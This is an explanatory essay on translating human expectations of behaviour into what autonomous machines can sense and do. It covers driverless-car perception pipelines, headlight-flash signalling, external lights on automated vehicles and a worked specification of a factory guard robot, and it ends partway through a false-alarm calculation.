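# Matching human ideas of behaviour to what autonomous machines can sense and do

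## What it means to match human ideas of behaviour to a machine

Robot vacuum cleaners, automatic emergency brakes, warehouse robots and driverless taxis are sense-and-act systems, which choose their actions from sensor readings without a person deciding each one. The people who build, buy or meet these machines describe what they want in ordinary words, such as that a vacuum should clean the floor and leave people alone, or that a car should give way when it ought to. The machine has only numbers from its sensors and the software that processes them, some of it written by engineers and some produced by training on examples. Someone has to express the ordinary descriptions in terms of those numbers, and the match is never exact.

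*An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (2021), by the roboticists Smart and Grimm and the law professor Hartzog, makes this connection central to an argument about legal fault. They ask how a court could blame a company for harm that its engineers could not have foreseen. They argue that a developer's ability to control and predict a system depends on how thoroughly the developer has shown it examples of the desired behaviour, and how well the developer has matched human notions of behaviour to what the system can do. People understand one another's behaviour easily. If you are waiting to pull out into heavy traffic and an approaching driver slows and flashes her headlights, you understand that she will let you in. But even very experienced developers, they write, can struggle to work out what sensors, software and learning will produce together.

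### From sensor to brake

Most driverless cars process information in a pipeline of separate stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and action. In their survey *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) report that these modular designs still dominate on the road, although companies such as Tesla and Wayve have begun to train the stages together. In a modular design, each stage passes on a simpler description of the world than the one it received. Engineers design it this way because a short list of objects saves computing time, and because people can inspect and rearrange it in ways they cannot with raw sensor data.

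A sensor turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal and then into a number. As Smart and colleagues point out, a camera pixel measures how much red, green and blue light reaches the lens, not the colour of an object. A white ball under a red lamp may produce the same numbers as a red ball under a white lamp, because the numbers do not record what made the light red. Sensors can also register things that are not there. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) mention lens flare that distorts a video image and manhole covers that send back spurious radar reflections.

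Perception turns those numbers into objects. It usually outputs a set of boxes, each with a category (car, cyclist, pedestrian), a position, a size and a heading. The next stage receives these boxes along with a map of the lanes and the state of the traffic lights. According to *MoST* (Mu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at the American driverless-taxi company Waymo, this summary leaves out a pedestrian's posture and gaze, the condition of the road surface, and obstacles that fit none of the listed categories. Perception modules also commonly apply a cut-off, so objects scored as too uncertain can be lost. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) warns that this loss can degrade both prediction and planning later in the pipeline.

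Mu and colleagues also measured roughly how much this loss affects prediction. When they gave a prediction network compact encodings of the camera images and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light) in addition to the usual boxes, the average distance between its best predicted path and the road user's actual path fell by 10.3% on Waymo's own dataset. This modest gain suggests that boxes contain most of the information needed in ordinary traffic. But an average over many scenes doesn't show how much the loss matters in the rare scene where the right prediction depends entirely on a pedestrian's glance.

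Prediction estimates where each object will go next, typically as several candidate paths with a probability for each. What another road user wants, or whether they have noticed the car, affects the output only to the extent that it changes one of those paths. Planning then selects one path for the car itself and discards the rest. Ullrich and colleagues illustrate how context can be lost by comparing a street beside a school just after lessons have ended, with a school bus waiting, and a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane. Perception marks a similar stretch of free space ahead in both. A human driver would slow down near the school because children may step out between the parked cars, and would consider whether it was a weekday or a holiday. The planner can slow down for the same reason only if an earlier stage passes on the information that there is a school.

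How the two stages are connected also affects the car's behaviour. According to Ullrich and colleagues, a car drives more aggressively when its predictions of other people take its own plan into account than when they don't. This difference follows from a decision about which module receives which input, though a passenger might attribute it to temperament.

Action, the last stage, converts the chosen path into commands for the brakes, engine and steering. Other people see the resulting movement but cannot tell from it which of the earlier stages produced it or why.

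### A nap in Changwon

This kind of trouble can happen with household robots as well as cars. In early 2015, a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, started her robot vacuum and lay down on the floor for a nap. According to CBS News, in *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015), the vacuum sucked in her hair and, she told a television network, kept running while she looked for the power switch; four firefighters had to free her. She lost some hair but was otherwise unhurt. The Irish Times, in *South Korean woman's hair 'eaten' by robot vacuum cleaner*, wrote that the machine had sucked up the hair "apparently mistaking it for dust".

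The vacuum probably had no category for hair or for dust, though "mistaking" one for the other implies that it had both. The interface specification for the Roomba 600 vacuums, made by the American company iRobot, shows how little information such a machine has. *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (Crowe, 2015) notes in an update that iRobot said the vacuum in Changwon was not one of its models, so the Roomba serves only as a comparison. Each side of its bumper gives a 0 or a 1, as does each cliff sensor, which detects the edge of a stair. The dirt sensor gives a level between 0 and 255, and a single bit shows whether the main brush motor is drawing too much current. No reading identifies a person or hair, so hair on the floor would show up, if at all, as dirt or as a strained motor.

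Smart and colleagues use the incident to show that even a simple robot can behave in ways a person does not predict. They presume that the vacuum did not register the hair as an obstacle and so did not avoid it. They add that its designers may never have thought about someone sleeping on the floor, which is more common in Asia than in Europe or the Americas. The woman may have assumed that the machine would go round her.

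### Two senses of "expected"

That assumption could have been a prediction that the vacuum would steer round her, or a belief that any decent vacuum ought to. "Expected behaviour" covers both. Among people the two mostly coincide, because people mostly do what others think they should, but they differ on a road where you expect drivers to speed and still disapprove of it.

Smart and colleagues are mainly concerned with prediction, whereas safety engineers tend to focus on proper behaviour. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by German researchers and industry engineers, argues that developers should derive a vehicle's required behaviour from sources such as laws, technical standards and society's expectations before choosing the technology. In its hypothetical case, an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian is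 about to step out from between two of them. The proper behaviour is to drive slowly enough to stop. If the specification doesn't mention that parked vehicles can hide people, the car may pass too fast. Nolte and colleagues stress that this flaw exists whether or not the car uses machine learning. If it does, someone must also label hidden areas in the training data.

The remedy depends on which sense is at stake. A good warning can correct a wrong prediction. If the woman had known that her vacuum could not tell her hair from fluff, she might have slept somewhere else. But a warning does not make improper behaviour proper, and warnings in a manual do not reach pedestrians.

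### Why developers cannot simply foresee the behaviour

Smart and colleagues give two reasons. One is mathematical: complex functions do not always interpolate predictably, so a system's behaviour in two known cases may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a case between them. They contrast this with a household thermostat, where a small turn adds a little heat and a larger turn adds more. Engineers can model that system with three parameters, and control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines, can guarantee that small changes in a reading will cause predictable changes in behaviour over a stated range. No comparable guarantee is available for modern AI models, which have far more parameters. Smart and colleagues put a modern convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition, at millions of parameters, and Nolte and colleagues describe AI models with up to trillions.

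*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the consequence with two video frames. In the first, a network gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next, which a person could not tell from the first, that probability is 26%, and "road sign" is now the most likely label at 67%. The numbers are illustrative and come from no particular test. Trained networks cope with most small changes, or they would be useless, but nobody can list in advance the cases where they will fail. Smart and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that nobody can predict the effect of a small change without having seen that exact change before.

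Their other reason is that a system's internal representations only approximate human concepts, and sometimes do not match them at all. A camera may register both a person in a red shirt and an apple as a blob of red pixels of a certain size. A person would be baffled to see the machine label an apple as a human being, because people also know that shirts are about the size of a torso, hang in folds and are usually worn by someone, and that apples are small, rigid and found on trees. Smart and colleagues thought it impossible to write all of this knowledge into a machine because there is too much of it, people find it hard to put into words, and it contains contradictions. For example, a hot-air balloon in the shape of an apple both is and is not an apple.

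Part of that objection is out of date, because nobody now tries to write the knowledge in by hand. Mu and colleagues, for instance, use image networks already trained on internet-scale data to describe whatever the category list missed, and such a network would seldom mistake an apple for a shirt. But the method is still the one Smart and colleagues described, with far more examples. If a detector labels apples as people, the developer shows it many pictures of apples tagged "not human", in different light, at different sizes and against different backgrounds, until the errors become rare. What the detector has learned then holds for images that resemble the training images. This resemblance is measured numerically, and two scenes that look alike to a person may differ greatly by that measure.

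### The semantic gap

Before anyone can train or test a system, somebody must state what it is for. A specification is that explicit statement, whether in words, logic, numbers or examples. Burton and colleagues call the difference between the functionality people intend, which is largely implicit and often ambiguous, and the functionality they specify the semantic gap. They trace it to three root causes:

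- The environment is complex and unpredictable. A city street holds too many kinds of road user for a complete description, and it keeps changing as new forms of transport appear and as people adapt to automated cars.
- The system itself is complex and unpredictable, with several kinds of sensor to reconcile and algorithms whose decisions are hard to decipher.
- People hand decisions over to the system. Once there is no driver to take over, the specification has to cover what the driver used to judge for herself, including legal and ethical questions, and even situations with no completely safe way out.

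Emergency braking shows how an intention narrows when it becomes a specification. Most people would state the intention as "brake if you have to". Rueß and Burton write EB for the braking manoeuvre and S for the set of known safe states of the car and its surroundings. Their requirement is EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that braking from any state in S must leave the car in a state in S. An engineer can try to prove this, but the proof would cover only the states that somebody thought to put in S, and the car must still recognise from its sensors which state it is in.

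Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning only moves the difficulty. A network can learn from examples what nobody managed to write down, so the developer no longer has to specify the behaviour in full, but must show that the learned behaviour meets the intention, which is as vague as before. Manufacturers narrow the gap by limiting what the machine has to do. They confine a car to mapped districts, or to certain stretches of motorway in good weather with no overtaking, and accept that the car is less useful.

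By 2026 the term "semantic gap" had taken on a broader meaning. Ullrich and colleagues define it as the discrepancy between the functionality a system implies and the functionality it realises. Their examples come from automated cars already on the road, which got stuck in wet concrete or failed to clear the way for emergency vehicles. Developers usually respond to such failures by adding a function for each case. Software that recognises sirens and their direction may help with ambulances but not with wet concrete, and each addition makes the system more complicated. If a specification requires a car to yield to sirens and its microphones miss one, Ullrich and colleagues would count the failure as a semantic gap. Burton and colleagues, who use the older definition, would not, because the specification matches the intention. The older definition is more useful for finding causes because it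 separates errors in the specification from errors in carrying it out.

Smart and colleagues distinguish three parties who write and read these specifications: developers, who build low-level technology such as sensing and control components; procurers, who assemble those components into a system for a particular purpose; and end-users, who use the system. One company may be both developer and procurer. Each party knows something the others need, and the four kinds of failure the article defines (syntactic, semantic, testing and warning) are all failures to find out that knowledge or pass it on. For example, if a procurer asks for a machine that finds people in red shirts, the developer should tell them that no such detector exists. The developer can supply one that finds red, person-shaped blobs, but it will fail under a blue light or when an apple is in range.

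## A driver flashes her headlights to let you turn

A developer cannot supply a detector for an offer, just as they cannot supply one for a red shirt. When the driver in the example from Smart and colleagues lets you turn, you see only a brief light and a car slowing down. You infer that she has seen you, that the flash is meant only for you, and that she will wait until you have turned. Most drivers make these inferences without noticing, so it is easy to underestimate how much a machine would need in order to make them.

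### What a flash can mean

Drivers flash their headlights for many reasons. According to the website Legalfix, they often do it to tell an oncoming driver that his headlights are off when they should be on, or are on high beam. Drivers also flash to announce their presence, to give up the right of way, or to warn of something ahead, such as a deer, a wreck or a police speed check. A driver who flashes from close behind usually wants the car in front to move over. The same signal can therefore mean "you go first" or "I'm going first". The person who sees it has to work out the meaning from everything else, including where the other car is, whether it is speeding up, and whether his own lights are on.

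Britain's official rulebook for road users, *The Highway Code* (2024), allows ordinary drivers only one of these meanings. Under rule 110, drivers should flash their headlights only to let other road users know that they are there, never to convey another message or to intimidate. Under rule 111, they should never assume that a flash is an invitation to proceed. Police may also flash their headlights from behind to make a driver pull over (rule 106). Under these rules, the driver in the example should not have flashed, and you should not have relied on the flash.

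Neither rule 110 nor rule 111 contains the words "MUST" or "MUST NOT", which the Code uses to mark legal requirements. Breaking them is therefore not in itself an offence, though a court may use the breach as evidence of who was liable for a crash. Drivers still flash to give way. The two senses of "expected behaviour" differ here, because people predict that the flashing driver will wait, while the official advice is not to count on it. A car built strictly to the Code would disregard flashes, but one built to predict British drivers well would take them into account.

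In Safe Driving for Life's *Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights* (2021), a British driving examiner describes how the courtesy can go wrong. Emily, a test candidate, was about to steer round some parked cars just before a side road on her left. A car was waiting to pull out of the side road, and an oncoming car was signalling to turn into it. The oncoming driver flashed his headlights. Emily said he was flashing her through, and she carried on. At the same moment the waiting car pulled out in front of her, and she had to brake hard.

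The examiner does not know whom the flash was for, or whether the other car would have pulled out anyway. But both drivers may have been right that it meant "go ahead" and disagreed only about who should go. Everyone in front of the car can see a headlight flash, and it does not show which of them it is for. Safe Driving for Life's *Communicating with other road users* advises drivers to think about what a signal could mean and decide whether it was meant for them.

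People also have to learn the convention. Renge (1996), in *Effect of driving experience on drivers' comprehension*, showed slides of 24 traffic situations to 32 novice and 31 experienced drivers and asked them what the signals meant. The novices lagged furthest behind on informal signals made with the car's own equipment, which would include a courtesy flash. They understood formal signals and hand gestures better. Drivers presumably learn what a flash means from experience on the road, since official manuals don't tell them. A machine would also have to learn it from examples.

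### How people settle who goes first

Researchers divide road users' signals into explicit ones, made to communicate (a flash, a wave, the horn), and implicit ones, movements that others read as signals (slowing down, edging forward). When they count both kinds in real traffic, they find hardly any flashes.

Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, recorded 701 encounters between drivers and pedestrians at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich. One observer watched the driver while another watched the pedestrian. In the 697 encounters with data on vehicle signals, they saw two flashes of lights, one in Leeds and one in Athens, and nobody sounded a horn. In the 475 encounters with data on the driver's hands, they noted a gesture in 19 (4%). Drivers mostly showed their intentions through how they drove. At a zebra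 crossing in Munich, 52 of 71 drivers slowed for the pedestrian and 39 stopped. When the researchers questioned some of the pedestrians afterwards, about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver and had gone by things like the vehicle's speed and distance.

These were pedestrians, though, and the example concerns two drivers. The observers also avoided rush hour and worked mostly on roads with a 50 km/h limit. Lee and colleagues expect more explicit signals at lower speeds and in deadlocks over who goes first.

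In *Communication Between Drivers in a Road Bottleneck Scenario*, Schuler, Quante and colleagues (2022) studied a place where deadlocks seem likely. They filmed 100 encounters between cars on a street in Braunschweig, Germany, with a 30 km/h limit, where widened pavements leave too little room for two cars to pass easily and neither direction has priority. They looked for headlight flashes, indicators, hand gestures and movements, and counted 838 signals. None was a headlight flash, and the only explicit signals were hand gestures. There were five of these, calculated by subtracting the other categories from the total, and three came after the cars had passed, presumably as thanks.

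The drivers in Braunschweig settled who went first by how they drove. The driver who went second usually acted first, by slowing or pulling towards the side of the road, most often 20 to 30 metres before the narrow part. Those who went first most commonly carried straight on at a steady speed. In 60 of the 100 encounters, the driver who arrived second went through first, so arriving early did not settle the order.

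The ratio of 833 implicit signals to five explicit ones exaggerates the contrast. Schuler and colleagues counted every movement as a signal, even driving straight ahead at constant speed, and a car is always either moving or standing still. They also could not tell whether drivers meant their movements as signals. Counting encounters is fairer, and at most five in a hundred involved a gesture of any kind.

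On motorways, drivers rely heavily on the surroundings as well. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, summarise a study by Felbel and colleagues in which drivers in Germany gave spoken accounts of lane changes. Implicit cues made up 42% of what they described and explicit cues, such as indicators, 13%. The remaining 45% was context, such as the spacing between vehicles, rather than a signal from anyone. These shares are rough because drivers can only report cues they noticed.

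On this evidence, people rarely rely on headlight flashes to predict one another, since there were only two in 697 encounters, or about one in 350. A developer with limited time would do better to work on how the car interprets slowing, spacing and position. The driver in the example also slows, which might have been enough without the flash.

An experiment at the University of Iowa suggests that it might not have been. In *Effects of Non-Verbal Communication Cues on Decisions and Confidence of Drivers*, Kitazaki and Myhre showed 65 drivers animations of two cars about to reach an uncontrolled intersection at the same time. The drivers rated how often they would give way and how confident they were about what the other driver intended. The explicit signals were hand gestures, which the experimenter demonstrated.

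When both cars were going straight across, the drivers took little account of who officially had priority. If the other car slowed, they became more willing to go but no more confident. If its driver also waved them on, they became both more willing to go and more confident.

The left turn is closer to the headlight example, because the other driver had priority and was giving it up. Slowing alone did not change what people said they would do, and it made them less sure of the other driver's intention. When the other driver slowed and waved, people were more willing to turn, though still less sure of her intention than when the car kept coming at a steady speed. A driver with priority who slows may be giving way, but she may also be looking for an address or about to turn off, and the wave helps to rule those out.

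The participants answered without time pressure, and their average age was 57, so the results may not carry over to a split-second decision at the wheel. Kitazaki and Myhre also did not test headlights. Still, their findings help explain why explicit signals can matter even when they are rare. A driverless car that never detected a flash could handle nearly all of its encounters, but it would be at a disadvantage when another driver had priority and wanted to give it up.

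### From a pulse of light to an offer

To make use of the flash, the software in a driverless car would have to establish five things:

1. **A pulse.** A single image cannot distinguish a flash from headlights that are simply on, so the software has to compare successive frames. At ten frames a second, a flash lasting a fifth of a second appears in only about two of them.
2. **Its source.** The bright patch has to belong to the headlamps of a particular car. Sun on a windscreen can produce a similar patch, and so can ordinary dipped beams that swing upwards as a car crosses a bump.
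3. **Its addressee.** The software needs to know who else is in front of the flashing car and whether its driver could see them. In Emily's case, parked cars hid part of the road from the driver in the side road.
4. **The slowing.** The car's speed has to fall over successive measurements, and by more than it would for a bend or a queue ahead.
5. **The offer.** The other driver has to mean that she will wait, and still mean it when the machine pulls out.

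Sensors can provide fairly direct evidence of the pulse, the source and the slowing. A developer can train a network to find pulses by having people mark the frames in which headlights flash. But these annotators would have to guess from what the two drivers did next whether a flash was an offer, and sometimes, as with Emily, even a witness in the car cannot say what the signal meant. A pipeline that passes on only boxes with positions and headings would also lose the pulse after the perception stage unless engineers had added a field for it.

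Developers have worked on parts of this problem for years. *Systems and methods for vehicle signal light detection* (Minster, 2018), a patent assigned to a General Motors company, describes a method for analysing a nearby vehicle's signal lights in camera images so that an autonomous car can act on them. A patent is little evidence of how well a method works on a road.

Waymo has publicly demonstrated a car responding to hand gestures. When Waymo was testing its minivans in Arizona, TTNews described company footage of one stopping at an intersection, waiting for other traffic and driving on when a police officer waved it through. A Waymo spokeswoman said the cars could tell police officers from civilians and follow hand signals. Waymo chose the footage, so it does not show how often the cars got this wrong.

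A police officer's wave is also easier to interpret than a courtesy flash, because the uniform shows that the signal has authority and the law specifies how drivers must respond. In Britain, rule 105 of the Highway Code requires them to obey police signals. Once the software has recognised the officer and the gesture, it mainly has to work out which vehicle the officer is waving at, whereas after recognising a private driver's flash it still has to work out what the driver means.

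### How far to trust a flash detector

Suppose a company has built a flash detector. The performance figures here are invented. An "approach" is any occasion when another car comes towards the driverless car while it waits to turn, and one approach in 200 contains a flash. The detector catches 95% of real flashes and fires falsely on 1% of approaches without a flash. At those rates, only about a third of its alarms would be real.

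To see why, take 20,000 approaches. Drivers flash in 100 of them, and the detector catches 95 of these flashes. In the other 19,900 nobody flashes, but the detector fires on 1% of them anyway, which makes 199 false alarms. So there are 294 alarms, of which 95 are real, or 32%. The same calculation in terms of probabilities is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of a cause once its effect has appeared:

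P(flash | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.005) / (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995) ≈ 0.32

False alarms outnumber real ones because approaches without a flash are so much more common. Catching every flash would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 32% to 33%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it from 32% to 83%. If flashes were as rare as Lee and colleagues found among drivers and pedestrians, with two in 697 encounters, only 21% of alarms would be real.

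Even a real flash may not be an offer. Suppose 60 of the 100 flashing drivers are offering the turn to the driverless car, while the other 40 mean something else or are signalling to someone else. The detector catches 57 of the 60 offers, so only 57 of its 294 alarms, or 19%, come from a driver offering the turn.

Braking improves these odds greatly. Suppose 90% of drivers who make an offer brake as they do so, and 10% of the others happen to be braking then for other reasons.

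| In 20,000 approaches (invented figures) | Approaches | Alarms | Alarms where the car is also braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash that offers the turn | 60 | 57 | 51 |
| Flash with another meaning or addressee | 40 | 38 | 4 |
| No flash | 19,900 | 199 | 20 |
| Total | 20,000 | 294 | 75 |

Of the 75 alarms in which the car is also braking, 51 (68%) come from a real offer. Braking is nine times as likely with an offer as without one, so seeing it multiplies the odds of an offer by nine, from about four to one against to about two to one in favour.

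That factor depends on the place. If the approaching car is near a side road where many drivers turn off, perhaps 30% of the others would be braking too, and the share of real offers would fall from 68% to 42%. The calculation also assumes that braking doesn't affect the detector. But braking tips a car's nose and headlamps down, and a poor detector might mistake the movement of the beams for a pulse. More of its false alarms would then come from braking cars, and the two signals together would be weaker evidence than the table implies. An engineer would have to measure them jointly on real recordings.

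On these figures, a driverless car that pulled out whenever it had both an alarm and braking would be wrong about a third of the time, which is far too often when a mistake may mean a collision and waiting takes a few seconds. It could instead treat the flash as a reason to keep watching. If the other car keeps slowing, an offer becomes more likely, and eventually the gap is wide enough to turn safely whatever the driver meant. This is close to rule 104 of the Highway Code, which advises drivers to watch for other people's signals and to proceed only when satisfied that it is safe. The flash may then save a little time, but the car does not rely on it for safety. However, the other driver may give up waiting and set off again just as the driverless car begins to turn.

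### Lights that signal to people

A driverless car also has to make its own intentions clear, without a driver to wave. Kitazaki and Myhre recommend that an automated car giving way slow down and add some equivalent of the "go ahead" gesture. Several companies have proposed lights for this purpose. *Visual communication system for autonomous driving vehicles (ADV)* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), a patent assigned to the American arm of the Chinese company Baidu, describes lights, in addition to those the law requires, for communicating with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Automotive Fleet reported on a road trial by Ford and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in which external signals came on more than 1,650 times around Arlington, Virginia.

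A new light is useful only if people understand it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Laboratory-based Tests Suggest the Use of External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022) summarises a study in which 30 people watched videos of a car with six kinds of display. These included a light bar, a pair of eyes meaning "I see you", the word "Yielding", a headlamp flash, and the "walk" and "don't walk" symbols from American pedestrian crossings. The participants liked the crossing symbols best. Unfamiliar and unintuitive displays stayed unpopular even after the researchers had explained them. People also understood better that the car would give way if the display changed when the car began to slow than if it changed once the car had stopped.

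An invented signal may be no less ambiguous than a flash. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which participants judged a pulsing light with a fast sound to be the best signal for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving". A pedestrian who confused the two messages could step out in front of a car that was about to set off.

Displays that show only that a vehicle is driving itself seem to change people's behaviour rather little. For *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) took a Cadillac onto Maryland highways in 2019 and, on some trips, fitted it with signs that labelled it as self-driving. A person was in charge throughout. Passing drivers stared longer at the labelled car, looked surprised more often and generally took longer to overtake it, but they were not significantly more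 likely to tailgate it or cut in front of it.

In *Please let me merge*, Ehrhardt (2025) tested how participants in Germany and Britain responded to lights that identified another car as automated when they were joining a motorway. In most situations the light did not change their behaviour, although in one they kept a greater distance. They cared more about how the other car drove, and preferred defensive driving, such as braking to let someone in, whether or not the car was automated.

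Developers could therefore signal through the car's movement, as the drivers in Braunschweig did, but people have to be able to perceive the signal. Lee and Domeyer report that Mohammad and colleagues used a driving simulator to test brief decelerations as hints of an automated car's intention. The hints had no measurable effect on the gaps drivers accepted when overtaking, possibly because such small changes in speed are hard to see in a simulator.

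Lights that signal that a vehicle is giving way have a stronger effect, and are more dangerous when wrong. Lee and Domeyer describe a virtual-reality experiment by Lau and colleagues in which pedestrians met automated vehicles in a space shared by walkers and traffic. Some vehicles had no display, some had one that showed only that they were automated, and others had one that also signalled when they were giving way. With this signal, people started to cross earliest and reported the most trust. But when a vehicle signalled that it was giving way and did not, 3 of the 31 participants crossed unsafely. Nobody did so when the vehicle had no display or showed only that it was automated.

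With so few participants, the figure of about 10% has a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 26%. People may also take more chances in a headset than on a street. The researchers created the contradiction deliberately, so the experiment cannot show how often a real vehicle would produce one. A real vehicle could do so if its lights came on as soon as the planning software scheduled a stop and a new sensor reading then changed the plan. By that time a pedestrian might already have stepped off the kerb. The light gets people to cross earlier only if they act on it before the car's movement confirms it, and this also puts them in danger if the car doesn't stop.

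In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization issued guidance on these lights, *Road vehicles*, for cars, trucks and buses built to run only without a driver. According to Lee and Domeyer, this document and an earlier one from 2018 recommend that the lights agree with the vehicle's motion and convey no more than three messages. They also recommend that the lights not give advice to other road users, because no designer can allow for every context. Neither document takes a position on whether vehicles need such lights. The recommendation against advice counts against the "walk" symbol, which the American participants liked best. A pedestrian who obeys the symbol may be safe from the car showing it but still walk into the path of another car in the next lane.

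## A guard robot specified word by word

A guard robot in a locked factory at night has a much simpler setting than a driverless car, whose lights have to work on any street. The factory's owner decides what stands where, and hardly anyone should be inside. Grimm, Hartzog and Smart (2017) use such a factory in *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems* to show how a procurer and a developer can match ordinary words to sensors. Their robot patrols the building, challenges anyone it finds, and raises an alarm unless the person has a security pass.

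A human guard could start work with little more instruction than that. For the robot, Grimm and colleagues split the instruction into four levels: single words, relations between them, assumptions about the building and the people in it, and complete scenarios. At each level the procurer writes down what she wants and the developer writes down how the machine will do it, so that they can see where their descriptions differ. The notation is looser than the logic software engineers use to prove programs correct. Grimm and colleagues intend it to show that everyone involved made a reasonable effort, which is easier than showing that the robot will always behave properly.

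### Matching words to sensors

The procurer first lists the nouns, verbs and modifiers she needs. A modifier is a property that matters for the job, such as whether a person is standing, sitting or lying down, or whether the lights are on. The developer then gives each word an equivalent that the robot can measure or carry out. The table shows five pairings from Grimm and colleagues, each with an invented case where the equivalent doesn't match what the word means.

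| Word | Equivalent in the robot | A case where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A person-shaped warm blob in the image from an infrared camera | An intruder crouching behind crates |
| Equipment | Anything other than a wall that a laser scan at knee height hits | A hoist hanging at head height |
| Security pass | A radio tag that the robot can read within ten feet | A stolen pass |
| Patrol | Visiting every place the robot can physically reach, at a set number of square metres an hour, with little backtracking | A storeroom up a flight of stairs |
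| Confront | Moving to within three feet of the detected person and asking for a pass | A worker wearing ear defenders |

The developer also has to tell the procurer where each equivalent fails. The laser that finds equipment works badly in bright daylight and misses tall, thin objects, so the robot may drive into a ladder if neither the developer nor the procurer raises the problem. The procurer can change the factory by having tall, thin objects put in containers, hanging drapes on the tables and keeping the robot out of sunlit areas. Or the developer can change the robot, for example by adding a laser that scans vertically.

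Once a word has an equivalent, the developer can test it separately with a unit test. For "person", the test runs the detector on labelled images and checks that it does not miss too many people or report too many who are not there. Another test might check that the robot gives a warning when the light is strong enough to make the laser fail.

### A robot that keeps asking

At the next level, the procurer combines the words into statements about what the robot should recognise and do. In the example, the robot always patrols. When it detects a person, it confronts them and then verifies their pass. If the verification fails, it raises the alarm.

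Suppose the human guard is walking through the factory with a valid pass. The robot detects a person, moves to within three feet, asks for a pass, reads the tag, accepts it and goes back to patrolling. But the guard is still in front of the camera, so the robot detects a person, moves up to him and asks for a pass again, and it keeps doing this for as long as he stays in view. Every component has worked, and the software has followed its instructions exactly. The procurer never wrote that one check is enough, because no human guard would need to be told. Grimm and colleagues write that she has to add another verb, "track", to fix this.

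"Track" then needs its own equivalent, which is hard to find because nothing in a warm blob identifies the guard. The software has to link the blob in one image to the blob in the next by position and movement, and it may lose the link when he walks behind a rack, or swap two people whose paths cross. Someone must also decide how long a check stays valid. If it lasts all night, an intruder whom the software has confused with the guard can walk around freely. If it lasts a minute, the guard will soon have to show his pass again. Grimm and colleagues add that two people in view at once cause a similar problem, so the procurer needs a modifier for the number of people.

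The same statements contain another gap, which Grimm and colleagues do not mention. The robot must always watch for changes in the equipment, but the statements specify no action when it detects one. It raises an alarm only after a person has failed the pass check, so a thief who carried off a machine before the robot came round would not set off the alarm. This hardly matters in a short worked example, but it would in a real contract, where someone would have to read the list closely to notice it.

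### From assumptions to whole scenarios

At the third level, the procurer states the range of conditions she expects. "Hot" might mean 35°C or more, and boxes might always be cardboard and of a certain size. She also estimates how often things will happen. In the example, the robot is moderately likely to meet a person and unlikely to find that equipment has changed. She might assume that the guard walks round once an hour and always turns on the lights. The developer can then ask what the robot should do if he comes twice or leaves the lights off. The robot can check some assumptions itself. If it is supposed to be able to see the whole space, it can raise an alarm when something large hides too much of it.

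The last level consists of scenarios that run from start to finish. For a routine patrol, the procurer sets limits on the size of the building, the number of corners, the amount and spacing of the equipment, and how often staff move it. The robot succeeds if it visits every part of the building within a given time, detects new equipment with a given probability, and triggers "no more than one false alarm for every n patrols". In another scenario, an intruder enters, tries to steal something and leaves. The procurer specifies where he may come in, how fast he moves and where the object is, and the robot succeeds if it detects him 80% of the time.

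Grimm and colleagues focus on what procurers and developers tell each other. They leave it to existing research to explain how a procurer finds out what end-users need, so a misunderstanding at that earlier stage could pass through all four levels unnoticed.

### Four kinds of failure

When a robot specified in this way goes wrong, engineers can look for the level where the error arose. Grimm and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, and Smart and colleagues give examples of each in their later article on legal fault.

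In a syntactic failure, the machine misidentifies an object or property. Smart and colleagues imagine a robot that patrols an art museum at night and photographs anyone it meets. Face detectors respond to patterns of pixels that usually come from a face, but a portrait can produce the same patterns, so the robot might spend much of the night photographing paintings.

In a semantic failure, people translate their intention into software wrongly or incompletely. The repeated challenges to the guard are one example. In another, a robot has instructions to approach anyone it detects after hours, and it detects someone on the street outside the window. It should probably not leave the building to question them. The detection is correct, but nobody specified that the person must be indoors.

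A testing failure occurs when developers don't test a condition that matters, or test it badly. Suppose they recorded all their test data on moonless Friday nights, when few people were about. A full moon changes the colours in the images and may confuse the detector. On a busier night, the robot may identify everyone correctly but fail to approach each of them in turn.

A warning failure occurs when nobody tells people about a limit they could have allowed for. Some cars adjust their speed to the vehicle in front, using a sensor that measures the distance to whatever is ahead. The sensor can fail if that object is too tall, has glass at the back or has something long and thin sticking out. The automatic speed changes can make drivers think that the car knows when to slow down, and a driver who is unaware of the sensor's limits is unlikely to realise when to take over.

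The four kinds overlap. Smart and colleagues apply all of them to the crash that killed Joshua Brown in a Tesla on Autopilot in May 2016. In their account, the sensors misidentified a truck as a cloud, the software did not implement the intention to detect everything the car might hit, the tests did not include backlit white objects, and nobody told the driver that the sensors were inadequate when the sun was in certain positions. They offer this as an illustration, not an investigation of the crash, but it suggests that the categories are more useful as questions to ask about every accident than as a way to classify accidents.

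### How good the detector has to be

Grimm and colleagues do not say what n should be in "one false alarm for every n patrols". The value of n determines how good the person detector must be and how much testing it needs. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose the robot checks for people 200 times on each patrol, and the building is empty. The detector has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it reports a person in one out of every 100 looks at a scene without one. If the looks are independent, the robot will make an average of two false challenges per patrol (200 × 0.01), and the chance of at least one is

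1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

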